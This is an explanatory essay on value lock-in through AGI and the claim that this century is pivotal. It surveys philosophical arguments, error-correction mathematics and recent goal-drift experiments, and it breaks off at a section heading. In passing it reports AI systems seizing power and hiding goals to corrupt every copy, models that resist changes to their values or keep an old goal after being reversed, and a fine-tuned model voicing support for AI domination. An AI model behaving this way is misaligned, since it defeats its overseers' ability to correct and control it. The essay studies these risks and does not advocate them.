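# Value lock-in through artificial general intelligence and the claim that this century is uniquely pivotal

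## What is the claim that AI could fix values permanently and make this century pivotal?

Value lock-in is a hypothetical event after which a civilisation's guiding values are no longer open to serious change. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a person can, would make lock-in possible for the first time, and that the resulting values could stay in place for millions of years. If they are right, and if AGI comes soon, people alive in the decades before lock-in may have more influence over the long-run future than almost anyone who lives earlier or later. This claim combines two older ideas, that a single generation might gain the power to shape all its successors and that the present is the most important period in history.

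In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a country, company or alliance that emerges from the development of AGI with unrivalled military power and wants a particular constitution to hold for ever. This group trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The group then either lets that AGI run the country or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Because the working systems' goals might shift as they learn, the group periodically reloads the original AGI and checks them against it. MacAskill compares this to Americans consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

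An ordinary constitution depends on later people to interpret and enforce it, and they have values of their own. In MacAskill's picture, AI systems would do both jobs and keep to the founders' intentions. The constitution could require almost anything, from free elections to adherence to a religion.

### What counts as AGI, and what counts as lock-in

The most detailed case that such arrangements are possible is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted in 2022. They define AGI as AI that matches or beats any given person at every task, in both quality and cost. Cost matters because an institution can do without human staff only if it can afford to replace all of them. They leave superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, out of the definition because they think their argument does not need it and that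 human-level abilities are easier to reason about. They do not claim that very stable institutions become possible as soon as AGI arrives, since developers may need more time to build AI with the right stabilising features. They also allow that AI somewhat short of AGI might be enough.

Finnveden and colleagues compare five pictures of the long-run future, one of which is their own thesis. Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a million years. Darwinian pressure might push all intelligent life towards reproducing as much as possible. Moral reflection might reliably lead intelligent beings to the same higher goal, whatever their starting point. The choices of intelligent beings might stay unpredictable for ever. Or, as they argue, society might be capable of settling into any of many different shapes and keeping it for millions or trillions of years, so that early events decide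 which shape it takes. The question of who gets to decide, and when, makes sense only in this last case. They consider permanent unpredictability unlikely. But they argue only that people could stabilise many different values, and they grant that one could reasonably think extinction, Darwinian competition or moral convergence the probable outcome.

Lock-in has several definitions, which differ on some of the most important cases. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot foresee such things as the weather. Without such an observer, a discovery that merely taught people where they were already heading would count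 as lock-in.

Global value lock-in is the special case that concerns values. Before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and any powerful actor is very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. Finnveden and colleagues also count a lock-in that ends before civilisation does, for example when aliens arrive after a billion years, provided it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

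An older definition of lock-in is based on whether change is possible. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which may be a world without humans, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a lasting dystopia. By lock-in he means that key aspects of civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry, a short reference article, defines it in nearly the same way, as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future. It is hard to say for whom change has to be impossible. For example, an immortal ruler might be able to dissolve the regime tomorrow but never choose to, while the subjects have no power to change anything. Similarly, if AI officials were designed to dislike certain reforms, it is unclear whether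 they would be unable to reform the state or only unwilling. Finnveden and colleagues chose their own definition partly to avoid having to settle this question.

MacAskill has the same worry. He thinks rulers who could change their minds but won't are among the central cases "lock-in" should cover. He prefers a broader notion, persistent path-dependence, with three conditions. The effect could easily not have occurred. It lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And it changes how good we should expect even the very distant future to be. The third condition excludes the countless accidents that alter everything after them without making it foreseeably better or worse. MacAskill considers the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but thinks lock-in so defined is a high degree of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between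 the two.

Four cases bring out the differences.

| Case | Ord | Finnveden and colleagues | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler who could change course but never will | Doubtful, since the ruler is able to make the change | Lock-in | Persistent path-dependence |
| A new world dictator who might still reflect, or give up power | Not lock-in | Lock-in only if the range of likely outcomes has already shrunk a great deal | Persistent path-dependence, since entrenchment is now likelier |
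| A society that has reflected for centuries and will probably keep its values, though it would still listen to a new argument | Not lock-in | Lock-in | Persistent path-dependence, if reflection could easily have led elsewhere |
| Human extinction | Lock-in | Lock-in | Persistent path-dependence |

Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish the reflective society from a dictator's rash decree. Their definition also allows values to keep changing within the smaller set. The economist Robin Hanson is stricter on this point, defining value lock-in as the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he complains that MacAskill mixes up different things under that name.

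None of the three accounts makes lock-in bad by definition, though Ord discusses it as a form of catastrophe. Bad values that lasted forever would be a disaster on the scale of extinction. But people might also want to secure basic human rights permanently, and Finnveden and colleagues note that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold. They think the most promising option is an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its members endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Whether this century is pivotal depends on whether the choice of lasting values is still open now and will later be closed, regardless of which values would win.

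### Where the idea comes from

C. S. Lewis described the core of this idea in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), well before anyone connected it with computers. In a passage that MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) reprints, Lewis argues that each generation has power over later ones, and limits the power of earlier ones when it rebels against tradition. If one age learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone who lived later would be subject to that age. However marvellous their machines, it would already have settled how they would use them. If that age had also thrown off tradition, it would be free of the past's control as well. Lewis calls it the "master generation", and adds that a still smaller minority within it would hold the power, with a few hundred people ruling over billions upon billions.

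Lewis did not explain how the arrangement would defend itself, but Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied a concept for that. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and suggested that surveillance and mind control might make one "perpetually stable". It could be good, bad or neutral. It could end arms races, which many independent states may be unable to do, but if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it, and there would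 be no neighbours who could invade, take in refugees or set a better example. A singleton locks in values only if whoever governs keeps roughly the same goals. A world republic could instead keep changing its goals for as long as it lasted.

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a single machine that would meet both conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself until it is too powerful for humans to stop it from achieving its goals. *Superintelligence* (2014), by Bostrom, argues that the first such system might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and that its goals would then determine what happens to all the resources that Earth-originating life could ever reach. If humans controlled the system, their preferences would determine this instead.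 The change might take only days or weeks.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky insists that programmers should never write their own philosophy, whether libertarian or socialist, into such an AI. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" instead. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree. This is far more open than a fixed code of law, but the moment when the AI is built still has a special role, because its builders choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them.

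Shulman put forward a more general version, which MacAskill reports in the 2019 post. It holds that the most pivotal time is when people learn to engineer the motives and values of the next generation, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing. This is close to Lewis's view, and it doesn't depend on the most contested part of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky story, a week-long intelligence explosion and a single machine that outwits everyone. It does require that those who hold power can choose the values of those who will hold it next, and *AGI and Lock-in* sets out to show that human-level AI would be enough for this.

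### The hinge of history

The other half of the claim, that the present is uniquely important, is best known from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that discoveries were changing the world faster than ever, and that people would soon be able to transform their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he went further, saying that if no other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could found a civilisation that spans a galaxy, and they could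 still destroy themselves first.

Parfit mostly asserted this in passing. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, identifies two views that would support it. The Time of Perils view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, concerns extinction. People have had the power to destroy themselves since the invention of nuclear weapons, and engineered diseases may soon add to it, while the wisdom to handle such power lags behind. In *The Precipice*, Ord expects that humanity will either act decisively within the next few centuries or, in all likelihood, permanently lose its potential. This makes the present special only if the danger later falls and people now can do an unusual amount to reduce it. If the danger stayed high for ever, civilisation would probably not last long, and there would be no vast future to protect.

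The Value Lock-In view is that people are close to inventing a technology that will let those alive at the time maintain their values indefinitely and so control the broad course of the future. MacAskill illustrates this with a graph of influence over a million years, in which nearly all the influence falls at essentially one point, the present. The Time of Perils view is less extreme because its dangerous period can last for centuries.

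The two views overlap, because extinction is a kind of lock-in on most definitions. They can also lead to opposite recommendations. A world government strong enough to stop every dangerous weapons programme would make extinction less likely, but it might also be able to fix its values permanently.

To test Parfit's remark, MacAskill replaces "important" with a narrower term, "influentialness". The influentialness of a time is how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than saving it for later. Expected good is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. He chose this measure to find out whether altruists who care about the far future should act now or save their resources for someone who can do more with them.

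By this measure, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they did not try and so changed nothing. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered the whole human future, without any way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but was not influential. Influentialness also varies between people alive at the same time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic may lack opportunities that a well-placed official has. The comparison always uses the probabilities assigned by the person making it today, who in effect asks whether somebody else, at another time, would do more good with the same resources.

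Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds the definition unclear in two ways. First, MacAskill treats time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, yet he seems to treat efforts to change a society's lasting values as direct spending, and Mogensen sees no principle that separates them. This matters for lock-in because one obvious way to influence such an event is to shape the values of the people who will bring it about. Second, MacAskill says that past people had less influence because they knew less, but he also says that the relevant probabilities are our own. To resolve this, Mogensen suggests imagining that the people of the time had tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and ours to judge how well it would have turned out.

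MacAskill uses this measure to state the hinge of history claim, that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live. He suggests that "among the most influential" might mean the top million. This claim is bolder than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries. MacAskill asks about people alive today because a peak two hundred years away would be a reason to save for later. His version also assumes that humanity survives. Mogensen objects that anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction, which was what made the present urgent for Parfit. The objection has less force against the Value Lock-In view, where the main worry is what a surviving civilisation will be like.

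### The argument as a series of premises

No single author states the whole argument in exactly this form, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. AI systems can preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years.
2. AI can put an end to human turnover, so that power need no longer pass to new people with new values.
3. An institution that relies on such systems can survive revolts, rivals and natural disasters.
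4. Someone will build an institution of this kind, and will do so soon, probably this century.
5. What it preserves will depend heavily on events shortly before, so influence over the long-run future gathers in those decades.
6. People alive now can recognise this influence and use it.

If all six hold, the hinge of history claim follows, or something close to it. Finnveden and colleagues argue at length that lasting goals and institutions are technically possible, but discuss only briefly whether anyone would want them. This is a large gap, because if lock-in is possible but nobody attempts it for a thousand years, the people alive then, rather than now, will have the unusual influence. MacAskill thinks the attempt would not have to achieve permanent lock-in at once, because rulers could use each period of secure power to arrange a longer one, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity.

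An early lock-in would not by itself make people today influential. A few officials and company heads might decide the outcome among themselves. Or outsiders might be able to affect the outcome but not know which actions would improve it, which would put them in the position of the hunter-gatherer. Each premise also has to be strong enough to count against a very low prior, the probability one would give to living at the most influential time before looking at the evidence.

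## Could an AI system keep the same goals for millions of years?

The argument for lock-in starts from the premise that AI systems can preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years. They could fail to do so in two ways. Hardware faults could corrupt the record of a goal, or the record could stay intact while the AI, as it learns about the world, comes to pursue different goals. Computer scientists have known how to control hardware faults since the 1950s, but nobody has shown how to rule out change through learning, and most of the doubt about the premise concerns this second problem.

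### Storing a goal without loss

People who want to bind the future have mostly relied on writing, which preserves only a little of what the writer thought. *AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought paper by Finnveden and colleagues, gives the example of the Bible, which records too little of its writers' views for anyone now to find out what they would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology creates. A stored mind would be more useful, because people could ask it about cases that its makers never considered. It might be a whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person did. Or it might be a new AI that had discussed the founders' intentions with them at length and kept a large archive about them from which to predict their answers.

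Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and people later learn to copy themselves. The text doesn't settle whether a woman with a thousand copies has a thousand votes. A mind that knew why the founders wanted elections could at least give an answer that fits their reasons.

A digital mind is a very large file of bits, each either 0 or 1, so it can be copied exactly. Faults will flip some bits, but an institution can keep several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit independently has probability p of flipping between two checks, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 1% this is about 0.03%, and five copies reduce it to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk by a similar factor.

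Suppose each bit of computer memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. An institution could store five copies of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data and, once a day, reset every bit to the value held by most of the copies. If the faults were independent, the chance of any wrong bit in a billion years would be about 1 in 10,000. Error-correcting codes are more efficient than plain copying because they add fewer extra bits, called check bits, which a computer can use to reconstruct a damaged message. For long enough messages, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as one likes.

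An AI also has to run reliably, because an error at one step of a computation can spoil every later step. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in 1952. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that he reasoned it must be solvable, since animal brains carry out long chains of computation with unreliable parts. His solution was to perform each step several times and pass on the majority result.

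The number of repetitions needed per step grows slowly as a computation gets longer. Suppose that n repetitions of a step reduce the chance of a wrong majority to e^(−cn), where c is a constant. The chance of any error over w steps is then at most w × e^(−cn). Keeping that chance below a target d takes about ln(w/d)/c repetitions per step, so the total number of repetitions grows in proportion to w log w. Going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the repetitions per step. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that von Neumann argued for this logarithmic overhead and that Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it rigorously. The result holds only if each component's error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, the voting components add errors faster than they remove them.

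Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the same approach with a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing. The researchers instead asked for each move separately and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of all others. If a single answer is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the vote picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). For p = 99.9% and k = 3, it fails about once in a billion moves. With k set to 3, a small, cheap model solved the puzzle without a mistake.

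Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the correct strategy in advance, so their experiment is evidence about faithful execution, not judgement. The experiment also depended on the errors being mostly independent. If the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that overlong or badly formatted answers tended to have correlated errors, and they discarded such answers before counting votes.

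Independence matters just as much for whole copies of a mind. Suppose the institution keeps ten copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. It loses the mind only if all ten are destroyed in the same year. If the losses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, per year, and about 10⁻¹¹ over a billion years. This calculation no longer holds if there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that destroys all ten copies at once.

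| Period | Chance of total loss, independent causes only | Chance of total loss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| A million years | 10⁻¹⁴ | About 63% |
| A billion years | 10⁻¹¹ | Practically certain |

A hundred more copies would not change the right-hand column. To bring the shared risk below 1% over a billion years, the institution would have to make events that affect every copy at once rarer than one in 100 billion years. A rate of one in a million a year is about what Ord's estimate of natural existential risk implies (1 in 10,000 per century), although Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation would survive most of the disasters that estimate covers. A shared cause can also come from inside the institution, because copies of one mind have the same flaws, and an argument that misleads one of them may mislead all ten.

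### How a goal can change without any error

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but it doesn't help if running the program correctly changes the AI's goals. An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If it changes its goals after reading a book, for example, there is no hardware failure to correct.

The risk that learning will change an AI's goals depends on how the AI holds them. They might be separate from the rest of its knowledge, for example as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Learning would then improve the AI's predictions without changing the formula, and its owners could preserve the goal by protecting one file. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought that are not clearly separate from everything else a person has learned. If AGI is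 like this too, Finnveden and colleagues see no way to be confident that new experience would never shift its values.

They do expect AI to lack some of the human causes of drift. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could avoid giving it the same tendencies. An AI with definite goals would also have a reason to protect them, since it can usually expect to achieve less of a goal if it stops pursuing it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that most value systems would therefore lead an agent to prevent any further change in its values. He treats this as an obstacle for people who want an AI to keep learning what is right. It would help someone who wants lock-in, but only against changes the AI can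 foresee.

A goal is harder to preserve when the concepts used to state it change their meaning. De Blanc calls this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an AI that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it has a better theory but no obvious way to tell whether it is meeting its goal.

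De Blanc proposed a partial solution and tried it on a toy problem. An agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. De Blanc's program searched for the translation between the two models that made actions and observations work out as similarly as possible in both. The best result out of ten runs matched the old right-hand end with the new one, as most people would, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes unmanageable for large models.

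Nearly everyone accepts the same answer to the corridor problem, but it's much less clear how to carry over a goal about persons, suffering or votes into a world of copied and merged minds. Several translations might fit the old concept equally well, so the AI's choice would add something the founders had not decided. An AI could avoid this problem by keeping its old concepts and describing every discovery in terms of them. Its goal would keep its meaning, but the AI might understand the world less and less.

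### The proposed remedies and their price

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could keep its goals even if its individual AI systems sometimes lost theirs. The main safeguard, as in MacAskill's example, is to consult unaltered originals. Whenever a new or important question arose, the institution would start up a fresh copy of the mind that interprets its goal. This copy would lack the experiences that might have changed the working systems, and would need to learn only what bears on the question.

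After a million years, however, there may be a great deal to learn, and different summaries of the same situation could lead to different verdicts. The institution could therefore start up many copies, tell each one the facts and arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies. If the verdict depended on the order, which the copies would consider irrelevant, that would be a sign of drift. It would also be a sign of drift if a less-informed copy heard an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy now wants and was sure that the better-informed copy had broken a rule the founders never wanted broken.

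Most of the institution's AI systems could try to do what the central interpreters would want, and ask when unsure, instead of interpreting the goal themselves. Supervisors could check these systems by comparing what they expect the interpreters to say with what the interpreters do say. The institution could also reset routine workers often to a well-tested state, and have several systems do the same task so that a vote removes random drift. An AI researcher that has to think about a subject for years could work under copies of itself that have spent much less time on it and must approve each result. A central source of interpretation could become a single point of failure, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several and settling their disagreements before anyone acts.

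These methods are good at catching changes that affect only some copies, but weaker against a flaw that all copies share. Suppose an institution exists to make people happy, and a mistaken argument persuades every copy, however it was briefed, that some cheap substitute is happiness. The copies then agree, so the methods detect nothing wrong. A less-informed supervisor might reject the conclusion, but it might equally reject a true discovery that sounds just as strange.

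An institution that feared this could refuse the inquiry. It could train simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep everyone else away from them. When it could not avoid a decision, it could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme, it could halt all philosophy, so that even an incoherent set of values would survive because nobody examined it. If that were not enough, it could also halt technological and social change, so that it never faced a situation its founders had not considered.

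A civilisation that stopped doing philosophy to keep its goals fixed could never find out that its values were mistaken. It would also be hard to develop technology without philosophy, because people have to decide how to use new inventions. The ability to copy minds, for example, would immediately raise questions about identity and rights. But a civilisation that halted technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, in one or two billion years. Repeatedly resetting and testing the AI systems could also do enormous harm if they have welfare of their own.

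Some values might last only if institutions refuse to question them. Finnveden and colleagues leave open the possibility that moral reflection leads to the same goal from any starting point. If it does, open-minded institutions would all end up with that goal, and only institutions that refused to consider some questions could keep a different one.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could prevent disruption, but less sure that AI systems could be aligned and kept from drifting. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources it wanted to eliminate. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could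 last that long in complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and put the probability at 20% at the very least.

Their high confidence about millions of years therefore relies on an option that few people would want. For a society that wants to keep discovering things, the case for such lasting stability depends on whether the milder remedies work.

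### Whether lock-in requires aligned AI

All these remedies assume that the institution starts with AI systems that pursue its goal. Getting an AI to do what its makers intend is the alignment problem, which remains unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues count an AI as aligned with an institution if it is good at achieving the institution's goal and its failures are accidents. An accident usually damages one thing in one place, and redundancy can repair it. An AI with a hidden goal of bringing the institution down would look for a way to corrupt all ten copies on the same day, which would leave no intact copy to repair the others.

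Lock-in may require solving an easier version of the alignment problem than the one AI companies face. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align systems far more intelligent than their overseers. The AI also wouldn't have to keep up with less careful rivals, because a dominant institution could ban them. The institution could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying each system's internal workings at length before using it.

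The AI's values may also not need to match the founders' exactly. A group might prefer to give permanent power to an AI that mostly shares its values rather than hope that its descendants will agree with it. Similarly, an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently from its makers, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with ordinary life. Finnveden and colleagues think the easier problem of achieving an approximate match can probably be solved with enough time and investment.

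*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* supports part of this. It argues that slightly wrong values are dangerous in an AI that pursues its own long-term goal as hard as it can, but that an AI that follows instructions safely can tolerate much more error. This fits an institution in which most systems only carry out what central interpreters decide. But the stability of an obedient AI depends on whoever instructs it, so the interpreters would still need the founders' values, and small errors in those values could affect a great many decisions over millions of years.

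Solving the alignment problem in time may be the harder condition to meet. If companies deploy advanced AI widely before anyone has solved it, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than human affairs are to carry on as before. They do not discuss whether such systems could build stable institutions. An AI that seized power would face its own alignment problem, because it would have to keep its goals as it learned and pass them on to its successors. If it managed this, its values would be locked in even though no human had chosen them. So people need to solve alignment to lock in the values they intend, but lock-in itself may be possible without it.

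### Evidence from current AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how well current AI systems keep a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives first, to tell each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it emails and news articles that pushed it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2, and the worst possible score was 1.

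All four models drifted to some extent. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain prompt to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with one to minimise emissions. Adding a sentence describing the goal as the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions and then return to emissions. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no investments against its goal in 240 runs, some of which ran to about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), though it sometimes failed to sell all the old stocks.

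Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's own past actions with meaningless sentences, models increasingly continued in the same way. They tentatively concluded that the models were mostly imitating their earlier behaviour.

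Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, most of them from 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models hardly drifted over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and showed them its full record. Several models that had been reliable on their own continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the tests. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the original goal.

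This matters for the plan to consult unaltered originals, because a fresh copy has only the information that the working systems give it. If those systems have drifted, their records may pass the drift on, which is a good reason to brief the copies differently and from independent sources. However, many of the models that Menon and colleagues tested behaved quite differently from one run to the next, and a vote can remove drift that varies in this way.

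Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and this gives the model tendencies that run deeper than a goal in a prompt and can work against it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes programming agents whose instructions conflicted with privacy or security. Under pressure in favour of those values, the agents increasingly broke their instructions. Drift away from those values was generally weaker, although Grok Code Fast 1 did drift away from privacy. Much apparent drift may therefore be a return to tendencies from training. Someone who wanted lasting goals would have to train them into the model, and experiments with prompts give little information about how long trained goals would last.

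In one of two experiments that let AI systems rewrite their own instructions, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and tools to revise it, in 54 separate runs. A run ended when the model declared itself finished or reached a limit, normally 20 revisions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts. This held even in the one run that Stroganov extended beyond the limit, in which GPT-4o made over 100 revisions and typically replaced about 30% of the distinct words each time. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the prompts were stable while a fixed original remained in place, much as in the proposed institutions. The result also covers only what the prompts contained, because Stroganov did not measure whether the models behaved accordingly.

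The other experiment gives less support to stability. The programming agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) began with different written values, such as openness or conservation. The six groups' average final scores spanned a range three times as wide when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements were longer and more specific to the task. The agents were trying to perform well, and revision seems to have weakened the influence of their starting values. An institution that wanted to keep its values would have to forbid its systems to revise them.

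Changing a model's weights can have unintended effects. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it also gave malicious advice and spoke in favour of AI domination in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned something general about what kind of assistant it was, as one would expect if values are spread through a network rather than stored in one place. Any institution whose AI systems keep learning through changes to their weights therefore risks altering those systems' values unintentionally.

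Supervisors could catch drift more easily if they could see what an AI is thinking. OpenAI researchers have come to understand a small part of a neural network in great detail, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that many copies of an AGI could do the same for a whole network. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could make its systems highly transparent. Supervisors can be less certain how far to trust a model's own account of itself. Arike and colleagues measured the trades that models made because models may misreport their motives, though the models' stated goals matched their behaviour fairly well. Drift is also hard to spot in an AI's actions because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, it builds up gradually from steps that each look reasonable. The paper proposes training a second AI to notice drift and correct the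 first.

No test of this kind could establish stability over millions of years. Even 240 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.25% per run. At that rate, if each run were a day's work, the first failure would come after 80 days on average. Confidence about very long periods has to come from the design of the whole system, as it does in von Neumann's circuits, where the parts fail often but the machine rarely does. Current models are also poor stand-ins for the AI that such an institution would use. Companies built them to help many users, not to hold one goal forever, and the experiments mostly left out the resets, votes and supervisors that the argument relies on. The results refute the idea that AI goals are automatically stable, but leave open whether careful designers could make them so.

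### The objection that values are not a separate part

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes a more basic objection: goals cannot be specified once and then preserved. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values back to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. Evolution has given animals many mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Later mechanisms, such as fear, imagination and social norms, build on older ones and correct their mistakes. These mechanisms work locally and often conflict, and the organism never combines them into a single score.

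Heylighen argues that a complete utility function for the real world is impossible because too many things matter and they affect one another in too many ways. He also rejects the idea that any goal could be attached to any intelligence. A mind whose values were separate from its knowledge could not tell what was relevant and would have to search through more possibilities than any computer could examine. He thinks language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. But he considers these values only acquired preferences. The models have no drive to maintain themselves and no goals beyond those their users give them, so they lack what makes biological values persist.

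If Heylighen is right, the simplest method of lock-in, storing a utility function in a protected file, won't work. But the proposals in *AGI and Lock-in* don't depend on that method. An institution could store an entire mind with all its conflicting tendencies, and could copy it exactly even if no one can summarise what the file contains. The AI wouldn't need a drive of its own either. The founders of a lasting constitution would want a system that faithfully serves whatever goal others give it, provided that the goal keeps coming from the stored original. Current models may also be less passive than Heylighen believes. Arike and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to do so.

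The stronger part of the objection is about adaptation. Biological values work because natural selection keeps removing the ones that fail, but it would no longer correct a preserved mind. That mind would stay the same while the world changed, so its judgments about situations very unlike those it was made for might be arbitrary, even if every copy agreed. If its values led the institution into disaster, the values would disappear with the institution. This limits lock-in to values compatible with keeping the institution running, but these could include a ban on certain weapons, the observance of a religion or a system of regular elections.

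## What changes when power no longer has to pass to a new human generation?

A ruler may hold the same convictions for life, but a successor may want something different. Whole populations also turn over within about a century. AGI could end this turnover, but how much that would help someone lock in values depends on why values changed in the past. AGI would remove the main cause of change if values shifted mainly because old people died and younger people with other views replaced them, but it would remove much less if people mostly changed their minds while they were alive.

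### Dictators and their heirs

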